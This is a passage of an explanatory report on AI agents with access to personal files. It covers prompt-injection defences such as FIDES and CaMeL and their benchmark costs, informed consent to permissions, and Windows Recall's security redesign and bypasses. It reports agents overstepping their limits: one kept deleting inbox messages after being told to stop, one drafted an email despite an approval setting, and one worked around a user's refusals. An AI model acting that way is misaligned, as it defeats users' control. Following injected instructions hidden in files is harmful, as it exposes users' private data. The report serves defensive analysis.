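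If the agent followed only the rule on recipients, the stranger still couldn't receive the tax returns, but the hidden paragraph could make the agent delete them or send them unasked to the accountant. Following only the rule on consequential actions would also stop the attack, but the agent could then send private data anywhere if the designer's own request led to it. Costa and colleagues consider that acceptable in some settings, since one can assume the user meant it.

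Labels offer little protection against ordinary mistakes. If the designer asks the agent to delete old drafts and it deletes the tax returns, the decision may have relied only on trusted data, in which case the rules allow the deletion.

### How FIDES lets useful work continue

The rule on consequential actions would also block a harmless request to read the invoice and email the amount to the accountant. As soon as the model reads the invoice, it can no longer send anything. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to get around this. It builds on an idea of Willison's for keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. For the accountant's email, it would work as follows:

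1. The program opens the invoice, stores the text and gives the main model only a placeholder name for it.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to find the amount due. The program stores the answer under another placeholder.
3. The main model asks to send the accountant an email containing that second placeholder.
4. The program checks the labels, replaces the placeholder with the amount and sends the email.

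The main model never reads the invoice, so its decision to send the email and its choice of recipient remain trusted. A policy can then allow untrusted text in the body of the message. The second model reads the hidden paragraph but cannot open the tax folder or send anything. At worst it returns a false amount, which is still harmful if the accountant pays it. FIDES therefore protects the agent's actions better than the accuracy of its reports.

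Sometimes the main model needs information about a file to decide what to do. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 user tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful injections with no defence and none with the label checks in force. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded three successes against FIDES, but they rejected all three after inspecting them. The cases they rejected across all the systems included some where the program had blocked the harmful step and others where the attack had changed only the wording of a message.

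The checks made the agent considerably less useful, even when nobody was attacking it:

| System, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four areas, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks with no checks, and FIDES completed about 50%. A user deciding whether to accept the protection would care more about this difference than about the result the paper's summary emphasises, which is that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks.

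Some of those failures are intended. In many banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by making a payment. If the bank details come from an untrusted invoice, no label check can establish that they are genuine, and a system that paid anyway would be open to invoice fraud. The agent should instead stop and ask the user. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the placeholders or opened data it didn't need. A better model should make fewer of these mistakes. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

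The CaMeL design separates planning from reading even more strictly. Its planning model writes a complete program for the task before it sees any of the data, and a separate model without tools handles untrusted text. Hidden text in the invoice therefore cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL also attaches limits to each piece of data on which tools may receive it.

The drawback is that the planner has to know what the data will look like before it arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed detailed descriptions of each tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks, whereas ordinary agents could look at the output and adjust. The paper describes writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. That seems fair for a calendar, which always returns dates and names in the same format. But a Downloads folder holds scans, letters and spreadsheets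 in many layouts, so a plan written in advance will work badly for some of them.

### What has improved, and what remains open

Researchers have since extended these designs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages. *Flowsh* (2026) brings information-flow control to the command line, which Li and colleagues' coding agents used to write files that their file tools had blocked. *Environment Steering* (2026) uses data-flow rules to try to make agents more useful as well as safer. Microsoft has also published software called fides-gateway, which suggests that it wants to take the idea beyond a research paper.

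Later work also suggests that the zero in the FIDES results may not hold for similar defences. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against attacks delivered through connectors. The defence greatly reduced the harm, but three types of attack still succeeded between 11% and 23% of the time. This suggests that the protection depends on how carefully developers set it up. It does not show that the original FIDES fails, because the tested version used its own policies and a different model.

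FIDES also leaves a known gap, which Costa and colleagues accept to keep the agent useful. It tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent sends a supplier one standard message if the designer's income is above a certain level and another if it is below. Neither message contains private data, yet the supplier learns something about the designer's income. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an agent that leaks information this way even though every action passes the label check. An attacker would learn far less from one such choice than from a copy of the tax returns, but an always-on agent makes many of them.

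On personal computers, the hardest part may be deciding which files to label as untrusted. Costa and colleagues labeled data as untrusted wherever AgentDojo contained an attack on that kind of data, so they knew in advance where attacks would come from. Nobody knows this about a real Documents folder, where a scanned letter from a stranger may sit next to the user's own notes. Windows and macOS already mark many files that come from the internet, which would be a sensible starting point, but files can lose those marks, and a document from a trusted colleague may contain text copied from elsewhere. If the software labels too much as untrusted, the agent will keep stopping to ask for permission, while labeling too little will lead it to treat the hidden paragraph in the invoice as the designer's own words.

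## Can non-technical users give informed consent to this access?

When a user clicks "Allow", the agent's maker can say that the user agreed to whatever the agent then reads, much as Meta did about Muse. Medicine has a stricter standard, informed consent, under which a patient's signature means little if nobody explained the operation.

To give informed consent to an agent's access to personal files, a user would have to know what the agent will read, where the contents will go, what it may do with the files, what could go wrong, and how to stop the agent. A typical folder permission prompt covers little of this.

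| What the user needs to know | What a typical folder prompt shows | What the user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent will read | The name of a folder or group of folders | Which files are there, and which ones the agent will open |
| Where the contents will go | Usually nothing | Whether the model runs on the device, and who keeps a copy |
| What the agent may do | That it can open files, and sometimes that it can change them | Which actions later tasks will involve |
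| What could go wrong | Usually nothing | How likely a mistake or a hidden instruction is |
| How to stop it | At most, where to find the setting | Whether old sessions and copies survive |

Better wording would close some of these gaps, for example by telling users that the model runs on a company's servers or that documents can contain hidden instructions. But no wording can tell people what is in a Documents folder they have been filling for ten years. The files they have forgotten, such as a scanned passport or a solicitor's letter, may be the most sensitive. A prompt also can't describe what the agent will do later.

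Many users also start with a poor idea of where their data goes. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) cites research in which people had partial or inaccurate ideas of how chatbots process data. It also describes a study in which British adults had difficulty understanding what privacy features did.

Stopping an agent can be hard even for an expert. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an open-source agent that a safety researcher had told to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

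A fair test of informed consent is whether users know what kinds of files they are exposing and what the worst likely outcome is, and whether they can withdraw. Many people fail even this test, partly because of the products themselves. Requiring complete knowledge would be too strict, since patients don't follow every step of an operation either.

### What happened with phone permissions

Phone users have faced a simpler version of this decision. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions on a single screen at installation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study which found that few users paid attention to these screens or understood them. It also cites 2010 research in which people accepted consent dialogs because the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate.

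Phone makers later switched to asking for permission when an app first needs something, such as the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why this suits phones better than agents. A phone app needs only a few things, and its request usually fits what the user is doing. An agent may need many pieces of data for one task, and nobody can list them at installation because the agent works out what it needs during the task.

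More prompts also wear people out. Researchers who studied "privacy fatigue" in the 2010s found that tired users are more likely to ignore warnings and grant too much access. Users who see many requests from an agent tend to accept them without reading, which is usually called approval fatigue.

### How current agents ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and then tried five commercial agents. They selected the 21 from 30 proposals from 2024 to 2026, excluding nine that were off topic, for example because they applied one policy to every user. They classified each system by how users state a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules.

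| Stage | Approaches, from least user control to most |
|---|---|
| Stating a policy | No way to state one; plain language; security labels; a choice from fixed options; structured rules; any rule the user can program |
| Turning it into internal rules | No user input; a model guesses the policy from the request; a model translates the user's words; ordinary code translates them; the software applies the policy exactly as written |
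| Enforcing it | The agent's own compliance; checks by outside tools; a model as judge; checking code that a model writes for each task; checking code that a model writes once, from the policy; ordinary code; the user's decision each time |

Twelve of the 21 proposals try to spare users the work of writing detailed policies. Eleven define policies with formal methods, which reduce ambiguity, and twelve enforce them predictably, without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is surprising because a person who can't withdraw consent has little control over it.

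Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT (in its chat and agent modes) in late May and early June 2026. They granted each agent a permission where it offered one, gave it tasks, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access. Users generally had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model they could barely see or control.

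ChatGPT's chat mode asked users about every action that a permission covered and did not let them approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings and used Gmail freely.

Claude let users set an action to "Needs approval", yet it created an email draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's maker, on 2 July. A user who fully understood the setting could still have been wrong about what the agent would do.

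Withdrawing access was hardest in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on local files. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, the app offered no setting to revoke that access. New sessions started without it, but older sessions stayed in the app's history and still had access if the user reopened them. The only permanent remedies Michael and Roesner found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

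These results cover products from two companies and exclude Copilot, Siri AI and Gemini. The products may have changed since the tests. In October, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. With this change, users see fewer prompts, but a model makes more of the decisions.

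### What technical users do

If better knowledge were enough, people who build software should handle permissions well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents such as Claude Code, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out access to email and other personal information.

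Yet 98.1% were more willing to grant a permission if it was read-only. That makes sense for someone worried about damage to code, but read-only access still exposes private data, as when an agent can read a folder of payslips. To keep to their own rule, users would have to know what is in every folder they open to an agent.

Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the real figures are probably worse.

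The practitioners may also have overestimated their knowledge. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees, who answered in their own words, described partial or no understanding. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

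This study is good evidence that technical knowledge doesn't by itself make people read prompts, but it can't show how many ordinary users would refuse access to sensitive data. The participants were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and over half of those surveyed worked in Sweden or Brazil. Ordinary users may do worse because they understand less of what an agent is asking, or better because they see fewer prompts and haven't yet formed the habit of clicking through them. Developers also commonly use version control, which can restore earlier versions of a file, but few families store their documents that way.

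### What ordinary users do

Two studies tested the general public more directly. Wu and colleagues asked 203 American adults to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what data it could share with other services. The researchers first asked about privacy, to make participants more alert, and warned them at each decision that the agent might collect data it didn't need. Even so, nobody gave the right permission for every item, and only 18.7% got at least 90% of the items right.

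Most of the errors leaned toward sharing too much. Participants shared data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and withheld it 62.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary. People therefore act on what they understand, but an agent that sounds sure of what it needs can easily mislead them.

Yan excluded people who worked in software. The 113 American participants supervised a scripted assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or private messages. Some participants approved every action themselves, while others saw only the actions that a model passed on to them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

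Writing rules gave participants the weakest protection, although it sounds like the most considered form of consent. Those who wrote rules blocked 39.6% of unrequested actions, while those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6%. The rule-writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers let it read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action.

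None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked any of them. Only ten of the 35 chose that rule. None of the 35 could have known what the tasks would require when they set the rule, and people answering a folder prompt likewise can't know which files the agent will need.

Participants in every group reported a strong sense of control, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that consent was informed. However, the study put no real messages or money at stake, and assignment to groups was not fully random because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later.

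Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, compared more designs but used simulated users instead of human participants. They built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios. User input greatly strengthened privacy and security in some cases, and AI help could reduce the mental effort, but no design was best in every case. A simulation like this can show how much protection a design loses when users get tired, but not how soon real people would tire.

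### How many prompts a day?

In Yan's 18-action day, people who approved every action saw 18 prompts, those with a model filtering the requests saw 10, and those who wrote rules saw 10.9 on average. An always-on agent would probably take more actions. Suppose it handles 15 small jobs a day with six actions each, or 90 actions in total, and the proportion of actions that prompt the user stays the same for each group. Suppose also that every job needs personal files and that the "Ask every time" setting on Windows produces one prompt per job.

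People who approved everything in Yan's study made quick decisions, averaging about 8 seconds each, while a careful decision took about 33 seconds, the median for the most protective prompt Hossain and colleagues tested.

| Setting | Prompts a day | Time if quick | Time if careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 90 | 12 minutes | 50 minutes |
| A model filters the requests | 50 | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |
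| The user's own rules, mostly "ask" | 55 | 7 minutes | 30 minutes |
| One folder prompt per job | 15 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Standing access | 0 | None | None |

Different assumptions would change the totals, but the problem would remain. Carefully approving every action could take longer than the chores themselves. Folder prompts take less time only because each answer covers everything the agent does with the files during that job.

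Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

About five in six people approved the command even when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue is only part of the explanation. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making automatic review the default. Its automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

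A reviewer like this may well protect people better than prompts do, but that protection isn't informed consent, because a model now makes the decision for the user. People can reasonably accept that arrangement if they are told about it, but users of Claude's "Needs approval" setting were not told.

### People who never agreed

Even a fully informed user can consent only for themselves. A typical Documents folder also contains information about other people, such as a partner's payslip, a child's school report or a letter from a friend.

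The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the context in which someone shared it. A woman who writes to her brother about an illness expects him to read the letter and perhaps tell their mother, but not to send it to an AI company. On Nissenbaum's account, he can't make that acceptable by clicking "Allow", because her expectations count too.

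Users don't need consent from everyone named in their files, because nobody could sort their own post under that rule. But they still have a duty to handle other people's information as those people would expect. For the letter, that might mean using a model that runs on the device, or keeping the folder away from the agent.

Members of the same household are especially exposed, since they often share a computer and always share an address. Michael and Roesner cited a Guardian report that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. Anyone who lived with him faced the same risk without having installed anything.

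Children depend on an adult to decide for them, and the adult may not understand the request either. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study refused to share a child's name 65.1% of the time, which suggests that people protect children when a prompt mentions them. A request for folder access doesn't mention children, so a parent who would refuse to share a child's name might still give an agent access to a folder containing every school report. The parent may also have no right to read a teenager's diary on the family computer, let alone share it with an agent.

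### Which remedies help most?

Letting users choose individual folders is the most useful change because they then only need to know what is in those folders. Users who can't say what is in Documents can create a new folder, put last year's receipts in it and let the agent open only that. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear limits. The drawback is that the agent can't find a receipt the user has misplaced in another folder.

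Narrow permissions can also accumulate. *AC4A* (2026) describes a proposed system in which a user types a request, such as access to the calendar for July, and a model turns it into a formal permission for the user to check. If two permissions overlap, removing one may leave the agent with the same access through the other. To avoid misleading users, a settings page would need to show what the agent can still open as well as which permissions the user has granted.

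**Permissions that expire** protect people who forget what access they have granted. Android removes permissions from apps that nobody has opened for months, but that rule wouldn't affect an always-on agent because it is always in use. Ending access to any folder the agent has not needed for a month would make more sense. Expiry would also have to cover old sessions, which kept their access in Claude Cowork. It can't recall data that has already left the computer.

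**Previews and plain-language summaries** have the best experimental support. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from an agent. In one example, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send report.csv, a harmless-looking file that contains the full invoice records.

With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. When the prompt also plainly stated the combined effect, participants approved 24.2%, but the study was too small to show that the statement itself made the difference. Most of the overall reduction came from the added details, instruction and log.

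Even with that prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Summaries like these depend on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the researchers' tracker caught 89.2% of violations, so a real summary would sometimes omit the danger.

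Safer defaults help people who never open the settings. In interviews reported in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), older adults grew tired when considering even a few of the ways a voice assistant might share information. The paper concludes that giving users "full control" over every such choice is impractical and that products should respect people's expectations by default. For an agent, that could mean having no access to private files until the user picks some, and not sending or deleting anything without a separate request.

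Wu and colleagues propose predicting each user's choices instead. Their model matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, but those participants often shared too much, so accurate predictions would repeat their mistakes. Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference.

### The case for broad access anyway

The strongest reply is that refusing broad access would deny people a useful tool because they can't meet a standard of informed consent that nobody meets. People who find computers hard to use may have the most to gain. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) worked with blind people who use screen readers to test agents that operate desktop programs. The study treated the agents' logs as sensitive because the logs could include screenshots and commands from participants' own computers. These users may therefore give up more privacy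 than others for the same help, and a preview is useful to them only if a screen reader can read it.

People also accept risks they can't fully describe when they hand an accountant a box of papers. This is sensible because the accountant has professional duties and a defined job, so the client doesn't need to foresee every step. Similar trust in an agent could be reasonable if the system around it enforced firm limits. The comparison is weaker for agents that people install and configure themselves. Pirch and colleagues found that running such agents securely takes detailed system knowledge and careful configuration.

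Non-technical users can probably give informed consent to an agent that opens one folder they chose and whose contents they know, especially if it must ask before it sends or deletes anything. Few can give informed consent to standing access to all their documents or a whole Mac. Adults should still be free to grant that access, but the maker should take more responsibility for the results, because a click on "Allow" is weak evidence of what the user understood.

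## How does the dispute over Windows Recall compare?

Microsoft faced many of these objections two years earlier over Windows Recall, which takes frequent screenshots of a PC and lets the user search them. Recall raised the same worry about software that sees nearly everything a person does, although it is not an agent, because it cannot send an email or delete a file. Microsoft has since redesigned Recall, and outsiders have tested the new version.

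### The first design

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for its new Copilot+ PCs and planned to release it on 18 June. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented Recall as a photographic memory for the computer. Someone who had seen a red sofa on a website but forgotten which one could search for "sofa" and get a picture of the page.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got Recall running before its release, on a machine without the special hardware, and explained how it worked in *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds. Software on the PC extracted the words from each one and wrote them as plain text to a database in the user's profile folder. The database held almost all the text the user had seen, sorted by app, and a record of actions such as minimising a window. Recall left out private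 browsing in Microsoft's Edge but not in Google's Chrome.

Beaumont agreed that all this happened on the PC and called some of Microsoft's decisions smart, but saw a risk from other software on the same PC. Microsoft described the snapshots as encrypted, but the encryption helped only if someone stole the laptop. Once the owner signed in, Windows decrypted the files for any program the owner ran, including malware. Beaumont tested this with an infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords and files and sends them to criminals. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the Recall data had been stolen. The text from several days of work compressed to about 90 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Beaumont also found that a second user account on the PC could open the database, although Microsoft had said only the owner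 could.

Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool called TotalRecall that automated the theft. It could copy a day of screenshots in two seconds at most, according to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool*, and then search or summarise them.

Recall also affected people who had never used it. If a friend deleted a message, or set it to disappear, the copy in Recall's database remained. An insurance clerk who looked up customers' records would have created a second set of them on the clerk's own PC, outside the company's control. Privacy specialists told Beaumont they were extremely worried about abusive households, where one person may be able to get into another's computer.

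Microsoft called Recall an "optional experience". Beaumont objected that it was on by default, and that buyers had to click through options during setup to turn it off.

The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said within days of the announcement that it was "making enquiries with Microsoft" (BBC, *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*). That autumn the ICO said it had learned of a "series of changes" and would keep assessing Recall before its launch, according to a BBC report reproduced by Downes (*Microsoft re-launches ‘privacy nightmare’ AI screenshot tool*). It does not appear to have published a conclusion. Its disclosure log for June 2025 lists a request from a member of the public for the enquiries (ICO, 2025).

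Beaumont and Hagenah tested a version of Recall that Microsoft never released to the public, so the mass thefts Beaumont predicted had no chance to happen.

### How the redesign works

On 7 June, Microsoft promised a clearer choice during setup and said Recall would decrypt snapshots only when the user authenticated (*Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*). A week later it postponed the release. In September it explained the full redesign in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024).

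Recall is now off unless the user turns it on, and people can remove it from Windows altogether. (When an option to uninstall it had appeared in early September, Microsoft said the option was a bug. By the end of the month it was a feature.)

The main technical change is a protected area of memory called a VBS enclave. The hypervisor, the layer that also isolates virtual machines, keeps this area separate from the rest of Windows, so that neither an administrator nor the Windows kernel can read it. A search now works like this:

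1. Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key. It also encrypts the search index, which could otherwise reveal what the snapshots contain.
2. A security chip in the PC, the Trusted Platform Module, protects the keys. Only code inside the enclave can use them.
3. The user opens Recall and signs in with Windows Hello, normally by face or fingerprint.
4. The enclave runs the search and releases only the results to the Recall window.
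5. After a time the authorisation expires, and the user has to sign in again.

Recall also limits how fast anyone can make requests, which would slow down a program trying to copy the whole collection. If it detects tampering with its security settings, it resets them to safe values. An icon near the clock shows when Recall is saving snapshots and lets the user pause it.

Users can exclude particular apps and websites, limit how long Recall keeps snapshots, and delete everything from a given period. Recall never saves private browsing in supported browsers. A filter, on by default, is meant to keep out passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers.

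Microsoft isolated Recall's screenshots more strongly than it later isolated agents, which run in a separate Windows session with no hypervisor between it and the user's. The screenshots are also better protected than the user's own documents, since an ordinary desktop program can open a PDF in the Documents folder without a face scan.

### What the filter misses

The technology journalist Avram Piltch tested the filter in December 2024, after Recall had returned to test versions of Windows. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, he reported that the filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops. It failed on a card number typed into Notepad next to the words "Capital One Visa", a loan application in PDF form, and a home-made web page that explicitly asked for a credit card number. Microsoft replied that it would keep improving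 the filter and asked users to report what it missed.

Piltch ran similar tests for The Register in August 2025, four months after Microsoft released Recall more widely. According to TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?*, the filter did much better, but small changes could still get past it. The table combines TechRadar's account with the Social Security example in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers*.

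| What was on the screen | What Recall left out | What Recall captured |
|---|---|---|
| A web form with card details | The form with labels such as "enter payment info" | The same form without those labels |
| A list of usernames and passwords | The list if the file contained the word "password" | The list if it did not |
| A Social Security number in a Word document | The number labelled "My SS#" | The number labelled "Soc. #" |
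| A photo of a passport | The whole photo | The photo partly hidden behind another window |
| An online bank account | Account and routing numbers | The balance and a list of deposits |
| PayPal | The page of recent transactions | The login page, with the username |

Piltch chose difficult cases, so his results don't measure how often Recall's filter fails in a normal week. They show that the filter depends heavily on nearby words, as PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* also concluded. Detectors that scan documents for prompt injection have a similar weakness, but an attacker has to find wording that gets past them, while Recall's filter can fail by accident, such as when someone writes "Soc." on a tax form.

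Even so, an imperfect filter is more than Windows offers for agents, whose folder permissions take no account of what a file contains.

Piltch found a second weakness in both rounds. Recall requires the user to set up a face or fingerprint login, but then accepts a PIN instead. Microsoft says this avoids data loss if the sensor breaks. With the PIN, Piltch could browse the snapshots from another computer through remote-access software. This matters most in the households Beaumont's contacts worried about, because a partner is far more likely than a stranger to know the PIN.

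### A second TotalRecall

In 2026 Hagenah followed up with a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. It waits until the user signs in to Recall, then takes the decrypted data from the program that displays it, which runs outside the enclave. The tool does not attack the encryption, and Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid". iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* quotes Hagenah's summary: "The vault door is titanium", but "the wall next to it is drywall." The tool needs no administrator rights.

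Hagenah reported the method to Microsoft on 6 March. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April and said that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall".

Microsoft has a point about the main attack. In its 2024 description, it said that the Recall window runs outside the enclave and that the design treats that window as untrusted. Any program that shows people their own data has to decrypt it somewhere, and malware running as the user can already read most of the user's files. But Microsoft also said in that description that the sign-in timeout "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to ‘ride along’" with a user's authentication. Few readers would guess from this that malware could wait for one sign-in and then extract the contents of the database. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Hagenah's view that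 the trust boundary "ends too early", which fairly describes the gap between the two sides.

Microsoft's defence is weaker against another finding. iTnews reports that Hagenah could also extract screenshots and read some of the information attached to them without signing in with Windows Hello. If so, that contradicts Microsoft's statement that snapshots are available only after authentication. Hagenah could also delete Recall data without signing in.

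The attack is still much harder than the one in 2024, when any program could copy a plain-text file at any time. An infostealer now has to be running when the user opens Recall, so it has few opportunities if the user rarely does.

### Apps that block Recall

Some developers decided not to rely on Microsoft's protections. In May 2025 Signal changed its Windows app so that its window appears blank in screenshots. The change uses a copy-protection feature of the kind that stops people from recording films, and it is on by default on Windows 11. Signal complained that Microsoft had given developers no proper way to keep private content out of Recall. It also pointed out that the workaround could interfere with accessibility tools such as screen readers, so users who need them may have to turn the protection off.

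The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard followed in July 2025. Brave had an easier job because Recall already ignored private browsing. Brave could tell Windows to treat every tab as private, an option messaging apps did not have.

These measures work against Recall because it collects what apps display, but they cannot keep an agent out of ordinary files.

### Recall in 2026

Microsoft has kept Recall but has not finished it. In November 2025, the company was still promoting Recall as a way to make its own employees more productive (Microsoft, 2025). Two months later, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under a different name. Microsoft's support page *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* still labelled the feature a preview in mid-2026.

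In October 2026 Windows Latest found an unlisted Microsoft app called Context Vault, or Project Pantheon. Users choose what to save, such as a web page, a file or copied text, and can then search the collection or ask questions about it, according to Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. The app takes no automatic screenshots, and people would have to install it from the Microsoft Store. The first reactions were still negative, as the title of TechRadar's *'Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall'* suggests.

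Context Vault would collect much less data than Recall but could share it more widely. The test version can use AI models in the cloud and includes a connector that could give other companies' tools, such as Claude, access to the data. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them. It also has not confirmed that the app will be released or that it has any connection with Recall.

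In August 2026, OpenAI added a feature called Computer History to ChatGPT on the Mac. If users turn it on, ChatGPT remembers what they do on the computer. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* compared it to Recall. ChatGPT's Mac app can also edit files, so the same product can now record someone's activity and act on their computer.

### Recall and file agents side by side

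The column on agents covers built-in and installed agents that can open personal files.

| | Recall as announced | Recall after the redesign | Agent with file access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Screenshots every few seconds, and their text | The same, minus whatever the filter and the user exclude | The files it opens during a task |
| New store of data | Yes, in plain text | Yes, encrypted | Not necessarily, but indexes, logs and chat histories can build up |
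| Where processing happens | On the PC | On the PC | On the device or on a company's servers |
| Who can read the result | The user, and any program the user runs | The user after signing in, and malware that waits for the sign-in | The user, often the company that runs the model, and anyone the agent sends it to |
| Can it act? | No | No, though the user can copy text or send a picture to another app | Yes, it can change, delete or send files |
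| Default | On | Off | Off in test versions of Windows; installed agents depend on their setup and permissions |
| Effect on other people | Keeps messages they have deleted | The same, unless the app blocks it | Can pass their information to a company or a stranger |

Microsoft's *Manage Recall* states that neither Microsoft nor an employer's IT staff can view the snapshots. Few makers of cloud-based agents could make the same promise about the files their agents read.

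The two cases are most alike in the trust they require. Users could not check Microsoft's claim that only they could read their Recall data, and it took a researcher with a working copy to disprove it. Most people who install an agent cannot check its developer's claims either. In both cases, encrypted messages also lose their protection once the user's device decrypts them. Recall could copy messages that the PC had displayed, and Muse retrieved Signal texts that a phone had already decrypted. The senders had not agreed to this in either case.

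The default setting matters in both cases too, because many people never change it. If Recall had been on by default, it would have recorded people who had never heard of it. People have to take some action to give an agent access to their files, but someone who taps "Allow" to get through setup may not be much better informed.

Unlike an agent with access to Documents, which mostly reads existing files, Recall creates a new record. That record can include things that no file contains, such as a disappearing message or an email the user wrote but decided not to send. Recall is therefore the greater risk for someone who keeps almost nothing on disk but spends all day in private chats, while an agent is the greater risk for someone with ten years of scanned paperwork.

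Recall's effects are also easier to undo than an agent's, because Recall can expose private information but cannot destroy the original files or act in the user's name. Turning Recall off and deleting its snapshots leaves no lasting effects, provided nobody has copied the data. Turning off an agent does not restore a folder it has overwritten or bring back a tax return it has emailed.

Microsoft's main fix for Recall, protecting its data with an enclave, would not work for agents. An enclave suits Recall because its data should go only to the user's screen. An agent has to take text out of files and use it in other apps, on websites and in messages to other people, so an enclave would protect the files only until the agent started work.

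Some smaller parts of the redesign would work well for agents. Recall's authorisation expires, for example, while "Allow Always" gives an agent standing access. Microsoft could require a fresh sign-in before an agent opened a folder of financial papers. But an always-on agent would then have to wait whenever its user was away, which is when people want it to work.

### Did public criticism produce better designs?

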